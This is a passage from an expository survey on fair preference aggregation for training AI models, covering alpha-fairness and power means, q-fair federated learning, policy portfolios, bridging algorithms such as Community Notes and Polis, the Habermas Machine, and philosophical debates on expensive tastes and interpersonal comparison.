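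The $\alpha$-fairness rule ranks options the same way as the power mean with $p = 1-\alpha$. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the sum, and $\alpha=1$ gives Nash welfare, which engineers call proportional fairness. As $\alpha$ grows, the rule approaches maximin. In the example, the top-ranked option changes at $\alpha \approx 0.69$ and $\alpha \approx 8.3$.

These formulas break down when a value is zero or negative, as reward scores often are. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) adds a positive constant to every value to prevent this. But adding 1 to every value in the running example changes the winner under Nash welfare from Y to X, because a gain from 1.10 to 1.45 is proportionally much smaller than one from 0.10 to 0.45.

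*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* avoids that problem with an exponential family. For $N$ people with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$ for an answer, the combined reward is

$$A_\lambda(r) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{\lambda r_i}\Big).$$

At $\lambda=0$ this becomes the average, and as $\lambda$ goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Rewards can be negative. Adding the same constant $c$ to everyone's rewards multiplies every term in the sum by $e^{\lambda c}$, and the logarithm turns that factor into an added $c$:

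$$A_\lambda(r_1+c,\dots,r_N+c) = A_\lambda(r_1,\dots,r_N) + c.$$

With the exponential family, adding the same constant to every group's rewards raises every answer's combined reward by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. This property is called translation independence. Adding a constant to only one group's rewards can still change the ranking, because it has the same effect as changing that group's weight. Comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each group, so the exponential family only partly prevents arbitrary constants from affecting the ranking.

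The drawback is that the ranking now depends on the unit of reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the ranking as doubling $\lambda$, whereas it would not change a power mean's ranking. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in the running example, X wins when $\lambda$ is above about −1.6, Z wins when it is below about −15.2, and Y wins in between. Those cutoffs would be half as large if satisfaction ran from 0 to 2.

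The paper says its rules satisfy six axioms, including translation independence and the Pigou–Dalton principle. Under the Pigou–Dalton principle, moving satisfaction from a better-off person to a worse-off one should not lower welfare as long as it doesn't reverse their positions. The rules can satisfy this principle only when $\lambda$ is zero or negative. A positive $\lambda$ favors the best-off, and as it grows the rule approaches the maximum, the opposite of what a developer concerned about fairness would want.

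The two families are closely related. If people choose among several answers according to an extension of the Bradley–Terry model, the exponential of an answer's reward is proportional to the probability of choosing it. Averaging $e^{\lambda r}$ therefore amounts to taking a power mean of people's choice probabilities.

Rules near the maximin end reward people for exaggerating their preferences. In an example from the paper, one person gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and everyone else gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Taking the lowest probability for each answer and rescaling so that they sum to 1 gives 1/3 and 2/3. If the first person instead claims 13/15 and 2/15, the result becomes 0.6 and 0.4, which is what that person wanted. The paper's remedy is to charge each person for the harm their report does to the others, which is possible with paid annotators but hard to imagine with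 ordinary users.

A single $\lambda$ also means that the same formula applies to all lagging groups throughout training. *APPA* (2026) replaces $\lambda$ with a separate weight for each group that depends on how well the model has served that group so far.

### A precedent from federated learning

Researchers faced a similar choice of objective several years earlier in federated learning, which trains one model on data that stay on many devices, such as phones. The standard method minimizes the average loss over all examples, so a device with more data counts more. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, pointed out that the amount of data from a phone can depend on whether it is charging or connected to the internet, which has nothing to do with who will use the model.

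Their alternative, agnostic federated learning, assumes that future users could be any mixture of the devices' owners and minimizes the loss on the worst mixture. This amounts to the worst-group objective from the previous section, with devices in place of groups. When there are very many devices, Mohri and colleagues suggest clustering them first, partly because the method's theoretical guarantee depends on the device with the fewest examples. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) notes that a typical device has only a few hundred examples.

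Mohri and colleagues illustrate the benefit of agnostic training with two devices that supply equal amounts of data. On the first device, the correct label is always 1. On the second, it is 0 or 1 equally often, with nothing to tell the cases apart. Standard training predicts label 1 with a probability of 75%, which gives losses of 0.29 on the first device and 0.84 on the second. The agnostic model predicts 50%, which makes both losses 0.69 and so reduces the worst loss from 0.84 to 0.69.

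As an argument for fairness, the example has the same weakness as the earlier one with a divided group and a united group. The second device's labels are coin flips, and the agnostic model lowers the loss on that device by discarding all the information learned about the first device, whose loss rises by 0.41.

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, wanted something less rigid and borrowed from alpha-fairness. Their objective, q-fair federated learning or q-FFL, is

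$$\min_\theta \;\sum_k \frac{w_k}{q+1}\,F_k(\theta)^{\,q+1}.$$

$F_k$ is the average loss on device $k$, $w_k$ is its weight and $q \ge 0$ sets the emphasis on fairness. The gradient weights each device by $w_k F_k^{\,q}$. If two equally weighted devices have losses of 0.5 and 1.0, the second has the same influence as the first at $q=0$, twice as much at $q=1$ and 32 times as much at $q=5$. As $q$ grows, the objective approaches the agnostic objective.

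Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server picks some devices at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each device calculates its loss and gradient, and sends back the gradient multiplied by $F_k^{\,q}$. It also sends a number that measures how steeply its part of the objective can curve.
3. The server adds up the gradients, divides by the sum of the curvature numbers and updates the model by that amount.

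The division matters because raising losses to a power makes the objective steeper in some places and flatter in others, so a fixed step size that suits one $q$ could be far too large for another. With the division, the developer can tune the step size once, at $q=0$, and reuse it for every other $q$. In a faster version, q-FedAvg, each device trains on its own data for a while before sending an update, and the resulting change in the model replaces the gradient.

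Li and colleagues tested the objective on four datasets. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five random shuffles of the data, and the variance of accuracy between devices.

| Dataset | $q$ | Average | Worst 10% of devices | Best 10% of devices | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0 | 80.8 | 18.8 | 100.0 | 724 |
| Synthetic | 1 | 79.0 | 31.1 | 100.0 | 472 |
| Vehicle sensors | 0 | 87.3 | 43.0 | 95.7 | 291 |
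| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.7 | 69.9 | 94.0 | 48 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 0 | 65.1 | 15.9 | 100.0 | 697 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1 | 66.5 | 23.0 | 100.0 | 509 |
| Shakespeare text | 0 | 51.1 | 39.7 | 72.9 | 82 |
| Shakespeare text | 0.001 | 52.1 | 42.1 | 69.0 | 54 |

Variance fell by 45% on average, with little change in average accuracy. The vehicle data raised that figure with a fall of 84%, while variance on the other three datasets fell by between 27% and 35%. The chosen values of $q$ ranged from 0.001 to 5, so a value that works on one problem is a poor guide to what will work on another.

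On two smaller datasets, q-FFL also did better for the worst-off group than the agnostic method, which is designed to help that group. With clothing photographs, accuracy on shirts, the hardest category, was 66.0% under standard training, 71.4% under the agnostic method and 74.2% under q-FFL. The agnostic result varied by about 4 points between runs, so the gap between the two methods may be partly due to chance. But an intermediate rule could plausibly help the worst-off group more than maximin does, because it is easier to optimize.

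### What carries over to preference training

Recalculating each group's weight during training can be applied directly to language models. Li and colleagues found that fixed equal weights for devices produced less even test accuracy than q-FFL. They suggested that fixed weights overfit devices with few examples, whereas q-FFL reduces a device's weight once its loss is small. Fixed weights could likewise cause a language model to overfit a small group of annotators. Trying several exponents and comparing the resulting models also makes sense for language models, though each attempt takes far more compute.

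The reassuring results on average accuracy carry over less well to groups of people who want opposite answers. One model can in principle be right for every device, as with the bird photographs, but no model can be right for all of these groups.

The formulas also differ in their exponents. q-FFL raises losses to a power of at least 1, while the power means in this section raise satisfaction to a power of at most 1. Defining loss as 1 minus satisfaction does not make the two equivalent. If a group's satisfaction falls from 0.10 to 0.01, the drop of nine-tenths sharply lowers Nash welfare, but the group's loss rises only from 0.90 to 0.99. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) proves that welfare functions over gains and their counterparts over losses have substantially different properties, and that the versions over losses are generally easier to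 estimate from data. With Nash welfare, a small error in measuring a value near zero can greatly change the result.

Some recent work applies these rules to language models in a federated setting. For example, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares the minimum, average and maximum with an adaptive rule.

### Choosing the exponent, or putting off the choice

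No theorem determines which exponent a developer should use. A developer can instead train a small set of models that includes a nearly optimal one for every exponent, and let people choose after seeing how the models behave. Kim and colleagues call such a set a portfolio. For a chosen fraction $\rho$, such as 0.9, and every exponent $p$ up to 1, at least one model in the portfolio must achieve at least $\rho$ times the highest possible power mean.

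The algorithm starts with the exponent $-\ln N/\ln(1/\rho)$ for $N$ equally weighted groups. With ten groups and $\rho=0.9$, this is about −21.9, and the power mean can exceed the lowest value by at most 11%. The best policy at the starting exponent is therefore also good enough for every lower exponent and for maximin. The algorithm then searches for a higher exponent up to which this policy is still good enough, trains a new policy there, and repeats until it reaches $p=1$. Because a power mean never falls as $p$ rises, the algorithm does not need to check every exponent in an interval. A policy is good enough throughout if its score at the lower end is at least $\rho$ times the best possible score at the upper end.

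The number of policies grows at most in proportion to $\ln\kappa/\ln(1/\rho)$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio between the highest and lowest possible rewards. This bound does not include the number of groups. In a simulation of disaster relief for 12 clusters of neighborhoods, one policy achieved at least 71% of the best possible welfare at every exponent tested, two achieved 90% and four achieved 99.8%. In a problem based on a maternal health program in India, two policies achieved 98%.

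Finding the four disaster-relief policies took 43 optimizations. These took little compute because the researchers were choosing from policies they had already trained, but with a language model each optimization could require another training run. A simpler method that trains only as many policies as it returns reached 92% with four.

In the running example, answer Y achieves at least 82% of the best possible welfare at every exponent, so anyone who accepts $\rho = 0.8$ needs only Y in their portfolio. A developer who can't settle the argument between Rawls and Harsanyi could reasonably choose it. But the small group gets 0.45 from Y and 0.55 from Z, and a guarantee about overall welfare can obscure differences like this one that matter a great deal to one group.

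Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, extended portfolios to language models. Their method, PALM, covers every set of weights in a weighted sum of rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, instead of every exponent. Its largest portfolios contained three to six models, and on one task it needed only 11 or 12 training runs to cover a grid of 14,911 sets of weights. Evenly spaced weights are a poor way to explore the options because different weights can produce nearly identical answers. On one prompt about killing rabbits for fun, a model with equal weights on two rewards answered almost exactly like a model trained on only one of them. PALM doesn't replace the earlier method, because a portfolio that covers all weights is not guaranteed to be nearly optimal for all exponents.

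Another response is to infer the exponent from people's judgments. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Learning Social Welfare Functions* that one can learn from a policymaker's past decisions which power mean they are following, even if the decisions are noisy. The decisions can be numerical judgments of welfare or comparisons between outcomes.

Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, choose the comparisons one at a time to learn as much as possible from each. They work with losses, so an exponent of 1 means minimizing the sum of losses and an infinite exponent means minimizing the worst loss. Suppose two groups have equal weight. In one outcome, the first group loses 1 and the second loses nothing. In the other, both lose 0.71. Someone with an exponent of 2 finds these about equally bad, since $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. Someone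 with a lower exponent prefers the first outcome, and someone with a higher one prefers the second. Each answer rules out part of the range of possible exponents, and the next question can divide what remains.

Becquey and colleagues tried this on four language models, GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout, with 100 trials from each starting point. The search took at most 10 questions on average and never more than 25, but the result depended on the starting point. In a disaster-relief scenario, every model was roughly utilitarian when the search began at an exponent of 1, and the models tended to be more egalitarian when it began at infinity. The researchers suspect that the early questions suggested a position, which the models then adopted.

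A search that quickly settles on a precise number therefore does not prove that the respondent holds a stable view. The experiment did not involve people, but the first few questions may sway them too. A developer who asks users or a citizens' panel for an exponent should run the search twice, once from each end of the range, and treat any exponents between the two results as still open to debate.

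## Rewarding answers that opposed groups both approve

A power mean uses only how satisfied each group is. A bridging objective also uses information about which people usually disagree with each other, and it rewards answers that both sides approve of. So far, people have mostly used bridging to rank online writing, such as comments in a public consultation or corrections to misleading posts.

### The case for bridging

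Social media platforms mostly rank posts by engagement (clicks, likes, comments and shares). Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, argue that this encourages people to write inflammatory posts. They want platforms to instead reward content that increases understanding and trust between opposed groups.

They find "diverse approval" the most promising signal, meaning approval from people who would normally disagree with the author. They suggest it tends to go with accuracy and good faith, though they admit the evidence is limited. It differs from majority approval because a majority can come entirely from one side. It also doesn't require agreement, since a reader can think an opponent's argument is wrong but fair and well put.

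Ovadya and Thorburn add that their methods could be adapted to systems that write text, such as ChatGPT. A developer could collect ratings of a model's answers, work out which raters tend to disagree, and train the model to write answers that both sides rate highly.

### How Community Notes scores a note

The largest test of bridging is Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch. Users of X, formerly Twitter, write short notes that correct misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original algorithm. It predicts rater $u$'s rating of note $n$, where 1 means helpful and 0 unhelpful, as

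$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is a global average, $i_u$ is the rater's leniency, and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness apart from anyone's viewpoint. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side of zero, which raises the predicted rating. The algorithm has no data on the raters' politics. It finds the values that best predict the ratings, so people who rate notes alike end up close together on the scale.

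The note term $i_n$ decides what happens. In the original version, Twitter showed a note to the public if $i_n$ was at least 0.40.

Suppose 70 raters on the left have a viewpoint of −1 and 30 on the right have a viewpoint of +1. Let $\mu$ be 0.2 and every rater's leniency be 0. All 70 left raters approve of note A, but only 3 of the 30 right raters do. To predict these approval rates of 100% and 10%, the note's terms must satisfy

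$$0.2 + i_n - f_n = 1.00, \qquad 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0.10,$$

which gives $i_n = 0.35$ and $f_n = -0.45$. Note B has the approval of 42 left raters (60%) and 21 right raters (70%), which gives $i_n = 0.45$ and $f_n = 0.05$. A has 73 approvals and B only 63, but B passes the threshold and A does not.

Adding the two equations cancels the viewpoint term, so $i_n$ is the midpoint of the two camps' approval rates minus $\mu$. Both camps have the same influence, although one has more than twice as many raters. Rewarding a high midpoint is weaker than requiring each side to approve, because a note C with 100% approval on the left and 30% on the right would also score 0.45.

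Many notes get few ratings from one side. To handle these, the fitting procedure penalizes the square of $i_n$ five times as heavily as the square of $f_n$, so it attributes ratings mostly to viewpoint where it can. If only left raters have rated a note and all of them approve, their ratings are 0.8 above $\mu$. The penalty is smallest when the procedure attributes a sixth of this difference to the note and the rest to viewpoint. The note's score is then about 0.13, far below the threshold.

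Wojcik and colleagues compared the new algorithm with an older rule that required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". In a survey of Twitter users in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the new algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the old rule reduced agreement by 22%. The new algorithm also raised the share of people who found the notes helpful by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

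The 41% is probably too high, because the researchers used the same survey to choose among eight candidate algorithms. A second survey in April 2022 found a 26% reduction, though it included some notes that scored below the publication threshold. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists some of the further safeguards in X's current system, including a check for cliques of raters who act together.

### Multiplying approval rates

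In Polis, an online consultation tool that has informed policy in Taiwan, participants vote on one another's comments. The software sorts people with similar voting records into two to five groups instead of placing them on a scale. It then ranks comments by group-informed consensus, the product of the groups' approval rates.

According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the software estimates each group's rate of agreement by adding 1 to its agreeing votes and dividing by its total votes plus 2. A group that has not voted therefore counts as 50% in favor. The designers chose to multiply the rates so that even one small group, if united against a comment, could keep it from scoring high.

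*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) compares Polis with Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya. Remesh usually works with groups named in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians, and scores a comment by its lowest approval rate in any group. With approval rates in place of average rewards, Polis's score is Nash welfare with equal weights and Remesh's is maximin. The table applies both scores to the three notes, leaving out Polis's adjustment for small numbers.

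| Note | Left | Right | Approvals | Note term | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 10% | 73 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 60% | 70% | 63 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| C | 100% | 30% | 79 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A count of approvals ranks C first, and the Community Notes formula ties B and C. Only the product and the minimum rank B first, and B is the only note that most people in both camps approve.

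However, the product of the groups' approval rates can favor a comment that most of one group doesn't approve of. Blair and colleagues consider two groups with 70% and 30% of the participants, and two comments that each have 60% approval overall. In each group, 60% approve of the first comment, so its product is 0.36. Everyone in the small group but only 43% of the large group approves of the second, so its product is 0.43 and Polis would rank it higher.

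An approval rate of zero means the same thing in every group, unlike a zero on a reward score learned from comparisons. But approval rates don't record how strongly people feel, and neither do pooled comparisons.

### A language model that drafts common ground

Community Notes and Polis choose among texts that people have written. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) had a language model write the text. They recruited 3,211 people in Britain, mostly in groups of four or five. The participants wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The model then drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and the participants rated each draft from 1 to 7 for agreement and for quality.

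The system had three parts:

1. The researchers fine-tuned Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on drafts that participants had rated as well written. It read the question and the group's opinions and wrote a new draft.
2. They trained a reward model to predict each person's agreement. It read the question, one person's opinion and a draft, and gave the draft a score.
3. For each new group, the system sampled 16 drafts, scored every draft for every member, combined the scores with a welfare function and selected the draft with the highest result.

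The main version used the utilitarian sum. In a test with 224 participants, people preferred its drafts to those of the original Chinchilla 80% of the time when Chinchilla's prompt included examples, and 82% when it didn't. Participants also preferred the system's best draft to the best opinion by another group member 65% of the time, but this was an easier test because the people writing opinions weren't looking for agreement.

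Ranking the drafts made less difference than these figures suggest. On 41% of the questions that divided the group, the system found a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. The fine-tuned model without the ranking step did so on 32%.

Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the statements reflected the particular group or were just broadly appealing. They secretly left out one or two members' opinions when generating some drafts. The excluded members rated their agreement 0.47 points lower than the others did, but rated quality about the same.

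They then varied the welfare function, selecting drafts by the sum, by Nash welfare and by maximin. Each rule should have done best on its own measure. For example, drafts selected by maximin should have had the highest rating from the least satisfied member. None of the rules had the expected advantage. The only difference that was clearly more than chance was that the sum did better than maximin for the least satisfied member, the opposite of what was expected.

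Bakker and colleagues suspect that the sum already favored drafts that dissenters could accept, so the other rules had little left to improve. The reward model may also be part of the reason. It learned from comparisons, so its scores for different people have no common zero point, which maximin needs and the sum does not. Maximin also depends on one person's predicted score, which is noisier than an average over the group.

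About half of the questions in the main evaluation did not divide the group, and on such questions different welfare functions tend to favor the same answers. The null result is therefore weak evidence that the choice of welfare function doesn't matter. But it does show that a developer can change the function without measurably affecting the people it is meant to help, so the effect needs testing with real users.

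### The Habermas Machine

Many of the same researchers at Google DeepMind later built the Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). It replaces the welfare function with a simulated election, in which a reward model predicts how each participant would rank the draft statements and a voting rule picks the winner. Participants then write critiques of the winning statement, and the system drafts and ranks revised versions.

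The follow-up essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* gives two reasons for using rankings instead of scores. Adding up scores assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, and it rewards people who exaggerate. The essay gives the Schulze method as an example of a suitable voting rule, which always elects the draft that beats every other draft in head-to-head majority votes, if there is one. The method is not a bridging rule, because three members of a group of five can outvote the other two.

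The critiques gave the minority more influence than its share of the group. Tessler and colleagues estimated how much weight the statements gave to each side's opinions. The minority made up 29% of the group on average, and its weight rose from 0.29 in the first statements to 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques.

In 75 groups, members also compared the system's statements with those of human mediators. The mediators were ordinary participants who received training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Group members chose the system's statement 56% of the time. Outside judges found the system's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority view.

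Groups that used the system also became less divided. The gap between the shares of members for and against a proposal grew by about 8 percentage points, but did not change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. The follow-up essay attributes most of the system's success in winning endorsement to the simulated election. Together with the null result from 2022, this suggests that in small groups, predicting people's reactions to each draft matters more than the exact rule for combining those predictions.

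### Bland answers and the status quo

A model can win approval from opposed groups by avoiding any claim that either would dispute. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that rewarding diverse approval could promote puppy videos without improving political debate, and they recommend combining it with signals that reward depth. They also discuss the objection that rewarding agreement protects existing arrangements, because social change often depends on conflict. They reply that bridging is meant to make conflict more productive rather than remove it.

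The Habermas Machine offers some evidence against both worries. Judges found its statements informative, and some opinions moved away from current policy. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. These analyses were exploratory, and opinions shifted consistently on only five of the nine questions.

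A randomly chosen example from Bakker and colleagues is less encouraging. Of three people asked about lowering speed limits, one wanted lower limits, one wanted to reduce some of them, and one was mostly happy with the current limits. The system generated a statement that the current limits were appropriate and that enforcement and education should be improved.

Blandness may also get worse as groups grow. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that seeking endorsement from very large groups could produce "short, bland statements". The essay suggests dividing 1,000 people into tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and merging the tables' statements in stages, though this approach still needs testing.

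Another problem for chatbots is that many divisions between users are harmless. In the MaxMin-RLHF experiment, some simulated users wanted explanations for schoolchildren and others wanted explanations for PhD students. A bridging objective would push the model toward an explanation in between, which might suit neither group. Giving each group its own answer makes more sense. Bridging is better suited to answers that opposed groups have to share, such as a summary of a political dispute.

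### Which disagreement the system measures

An answer that bridges one division can still deepen another. Wojcik and colleagues used a single scale of viewpoints because adding a second barely improved predictions in their data of about 7,000 notes. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) repeated the analysis with 2.3 million notes and 213 million ratings. They found a second division, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Including it improved predictions of ratings not used to fit the model, while a third division added little.

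Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that were also close to neutral on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. A model with one scale treats the unpublished notes as less helpful and does not record that one side of the second division liked them.

This doesn't prove that X should have published the notes. They also scored low in the two-scale model, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave the question open. A note that only people with high trust in institutions find helpful hasn't bridged the division between them and people with low trust. The one-scale model is more clearly at fault when two people with the same politics but different levels of trust both approve of a note, because it doesn't count their agreement as bridging a division.

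Polis has a similar weakness, since its scores depend on how the software clusters people. Blair and colleagues propose using many divisions instead of one. Each comment splits participants into those who approve of it and those who don't. The method scores a comment by averaging how well it bridges each of these splits. One version gives a comment a higher score when the people who approve of it disagree with one another about many other comments. On real voting data, these measures were much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's.

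One drawback of averaging over every comment is that a division counts more when more comments touch on it. People could also influence the result by submitting many comments about the same issue.

### Errors that both sides share

Opposed groups can agree on something false or unjust. Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority that is common on both the left and the right. They suggest that designers may need extra constraints on what a system may reward. Tessler and colleagues warn that the Habermas Machine does not check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. They recommend using it within a larger process that includes expert testimony.

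There is some evidence that politically balanced crowds judge accuracy well. Wojcik and colleagues cite a study in which ratings from small, balanced groups predicted whether most professional fact-checkers would call a headline true. Their own surveys are less useful here because they measured whether a note made people less likely to believe a post, and a persuasive but mistaken note would also have counted as a success.

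The original Community Notes algorithm could even reinforce a shared error. After a first round of scoring, it dropped raters whose ratings had matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, then scored the notes again. This removed careless and malicious raters, but it could also remove people who were right when most others were wrong.

A minority that belongs to neither main camp is especially vulnerable. Suppose the left and the right each make up 48% of raters, and 90% of each camp approves of an answer that insults the remaining 4%. If the system recognizes only the two camps, the lowest approval rate in any group is about 90%. If the minority counts as a third group and nobody in it approves, the lowest rate falls to zero.

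## What reward scores must mean, and groups that are hard to please

Reward scores, unlike approval rates, have no shared zero point. Comparisons determine only the differences between a group's scores, and even these depend on an assumption about how consistently people choose.

Suppose two groups prefer one answer to another equally strongly. People in the first group skim both answers and pick the one they prefer 73% of the time, while people in the second read carefully and pick it 95% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula treats everyone's choices as equally noisy, so it gives the first group a reward gap of 1 and the second a gap of about 3. The data would look the same if both groups were equally careful and the second cared about three times as much.

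### What each rule needs

In the running example, answers X, Y and Z give the large group scores of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55. The table keeps those scores and changes only the small group's. The same comparisons fit every row, as long as the developer changes the assumed noise for the last row.

| Small group's scores for X, Y, Z | Sum | Nash welfare | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.10, 0.45, 0.55 | X | Y | Z |
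| Plus 1: 1.10, 1.45, 1.55 | X | X | X |
| Times 10: 1.0, 4.5, 5.5 | Z | Y | X |

Adding 1 to the small group's scores raises every answer's weighted sum by 0.2, so X stays ahead. Nash welfare switches to X, as it did when both groups' scores rose by 1. Multiplying the small group's scores by 10 makes its gains large enough to dominate the weighted sum and change which answer wins, but Nash welfare's choice stays the same because every answer's Nash welfare rises by the same factor. After either change, the small group never has the lower score, so maximin picks the large group's favorite.

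Summing the groups' scores requires a unit that the groups share but no zero point, while Nash welfare requires a meaningful zero for each group but no shared unit. Maximin requires only a way to tell which of two groups is worse off, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973). He added that it is unclear what observation could establish even that.

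Zhong and colleagues had to choose a zero point to use Nash welfare. They add a constant, $C_0$, to every group's reward. To make all values positive, $C_0$ must exceed $M$, the largest absolute value a reward can have before the constant is added. Comparisons cannot determine $C_0$, and they note that different constants may lead to different best models.

The constant also controls how egalitarian the rule is. If $C_0 = 1.1M$, group values can range from $0.1M$ to $2.1M$, and Nash welfare can give a badly served group 21 times the influence of a well-served group of the same size. If $C_0 = 10M$, the ratio is at most 1.2, and the rule is almost the same as the sum. In the running example, adding 0.18 to both groups' scores changes the option Nash welfare selects from Y to X.

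### Expensive tastes

Even perfect measurement would not settle whether the group with the lowest score deserves priority. In *What Is Equality?*, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1981) imagined a wealthy father writing a will for several children, one of them blind and another a playboy with "champagne tastes". If the father wants his children to be equally satisfied with their lives, he should leave extra money to both the blind child and the playboy. Most people accept this for the blind child but see no reason to give the playboy more.

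Arrow made a related objection to maximin. Someone who cannot enjoy much of anything may well be the worst-off person in a society. Maximin would then base distribution policy on that person, even though extra income gives them little satisfaction.

Rawls answered that people are partly responsible for their preferences, because they help to form them and can adjust them to what they can fairly expect. A person who is miserable without fine wine therefore has no claim to a higher income than one who is happy with milk, bread and beans. This is one reason he measured advantage by primary goods, such as income and liberties, instead of satisfaction.

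Arrow thought Rawls's list of primary goods didn't account for people with greater needs. A hemophiliac who spent about $4,000 a year on treatment was not as well off as a healthy person with the same income. Rawls could add health to the list, but he would then have to weigh health against wealth, which is as hard as comparing people's satisfaction.

In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989), G. A. Cohen agreed that expensive tastes defeat the case for equal welfare, but denied that they support primary goods. For Cohen, the important question is whether a disadvantage comes from choice or bad luck. Someone who needs dialysis has a claim on others, and so does someone stuck, through no fault of their own, with a taste that costs a lot to satisfy. Someone who shops at an expensive store because they can't be bothered to walk to the market does not. Cohen also found Rawls's answer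 hard to reconcile with Rawls's own views on effort. Rawls thought that people's willingness to work hard depends partly on luck, and the same is surely true of their tastes.

Cohen's distinction is more convincing than a blanket rule about tastes, but it can be hard to apply. He admitted that it is often unclear whether grumpy people can help being grumpy.

### How 1% of users can determine the model

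When several groups share a model, satisfying a demanding group makes the answers worse for other users. Suppose 1% of users give every answer a low score, and a developer can choose among four trained models. Model 1 is the best possible for the other 99%, and Model 4 is the best possible for the 1%.

| Model | Other 99% | Hard-to-please 1% | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.495 |
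| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.892 |
| Model 2 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.793 |
| Model 3 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.555 |
| Model 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.199 |

Maximin chooses Model 4. Compared with Model 1, each member of the small group gains 0.05 and everyone else loses 0.70, so the total loss is 1,386 times the total gain. Maximin doesn't weight groups by size, so the result would be the same if the group were 0.01% of users. MaxMin-RLHF, which trains on whichever group currently has the lowest value, would train on this group's reward in every round. Only the KL penalty would limit everyone else's loss.

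We can't tell from the score alone why it is low. The group's members may speak a dialect that the models misunderstand, which is the kind of bad luck that Cohen thought gives people a claim. Or they may have decided to dislike anything an AI writes. They may also not be dissatisfied at all, because a reward model fitted to comparisons has an arbitrary zero point, which could produce the same low scores.

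### Changing what the rule compares

Dworkin used the example of two people, Jack and Jill, to discuss a similar problem. They have equal resources and similar lives but different standards. To correct for their standards, we could ask each to compare their life with the worst or best life they can imagine. Suppose Jack thinks his life is far better than the worst and far worse than the best, while Jill thinks hers is close to both. Jill then seems worse off when we compare with the worst life, but Jack seems worse off when we compare with the best. Dworkin argued that these answers reveal differences in their beliefs rather than in their lives, and that no such baseline tells us what each person is owed.

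Developers face the same difficulty when they adjust reward scores. Each rule in the next table is a reasonable response to the hard-to-please group, but they lead to different choices of model.

| Rule | Choice | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the smallest gain over the reference model | Model 3 | The reference model is a fair starting point for every group |
| Minimize the largest shortfall from a group's own best model | Model 1 | A group has no complaint if it gets nearly the best it could |
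| Stretch each group's scores to run from 0 to 1, then apply maximin | Model 2 | Going from worst to best matters equally to every group |
| Require at least 0.07 for every group, then maximize the sum | Model 2 | A score of 0.07 is adequate for every group |

**Gains over the reference model.** Subtracting each group's value under the reference model removes the arbitrary zero point. *Projection Optimization* does the equivalent by requiring every reward to have the same average under a known base model. A developer could instead use a particular answer as the zero, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes using "I don't know" this way. Comparing groups with this zero makes sense only if they find that reply equally useful.

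Gains must still be measured in a unit that all groups share, and a group that can't gain much still has too much influence. The small group can gain at most 0.06 over the reference model, so the rule selects Model 3, under which the other 99% give up most of the improvement they could have had.

Scoring each group by its **shortfall from its own best possible score** also makes the choice of zero point irrelevant, and it prevents a group that nothing can please from controlling the result. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) recommends this rule for training AI agents to work with unfamiliar partners. Training that focuses on the lowest score can get stuck on situations where every strategy does equally badly. The shortfall in those situations is always zero, so they no longer affect training. Subtracting each group's lowest possible loss in group-robust training applies the same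 idea.

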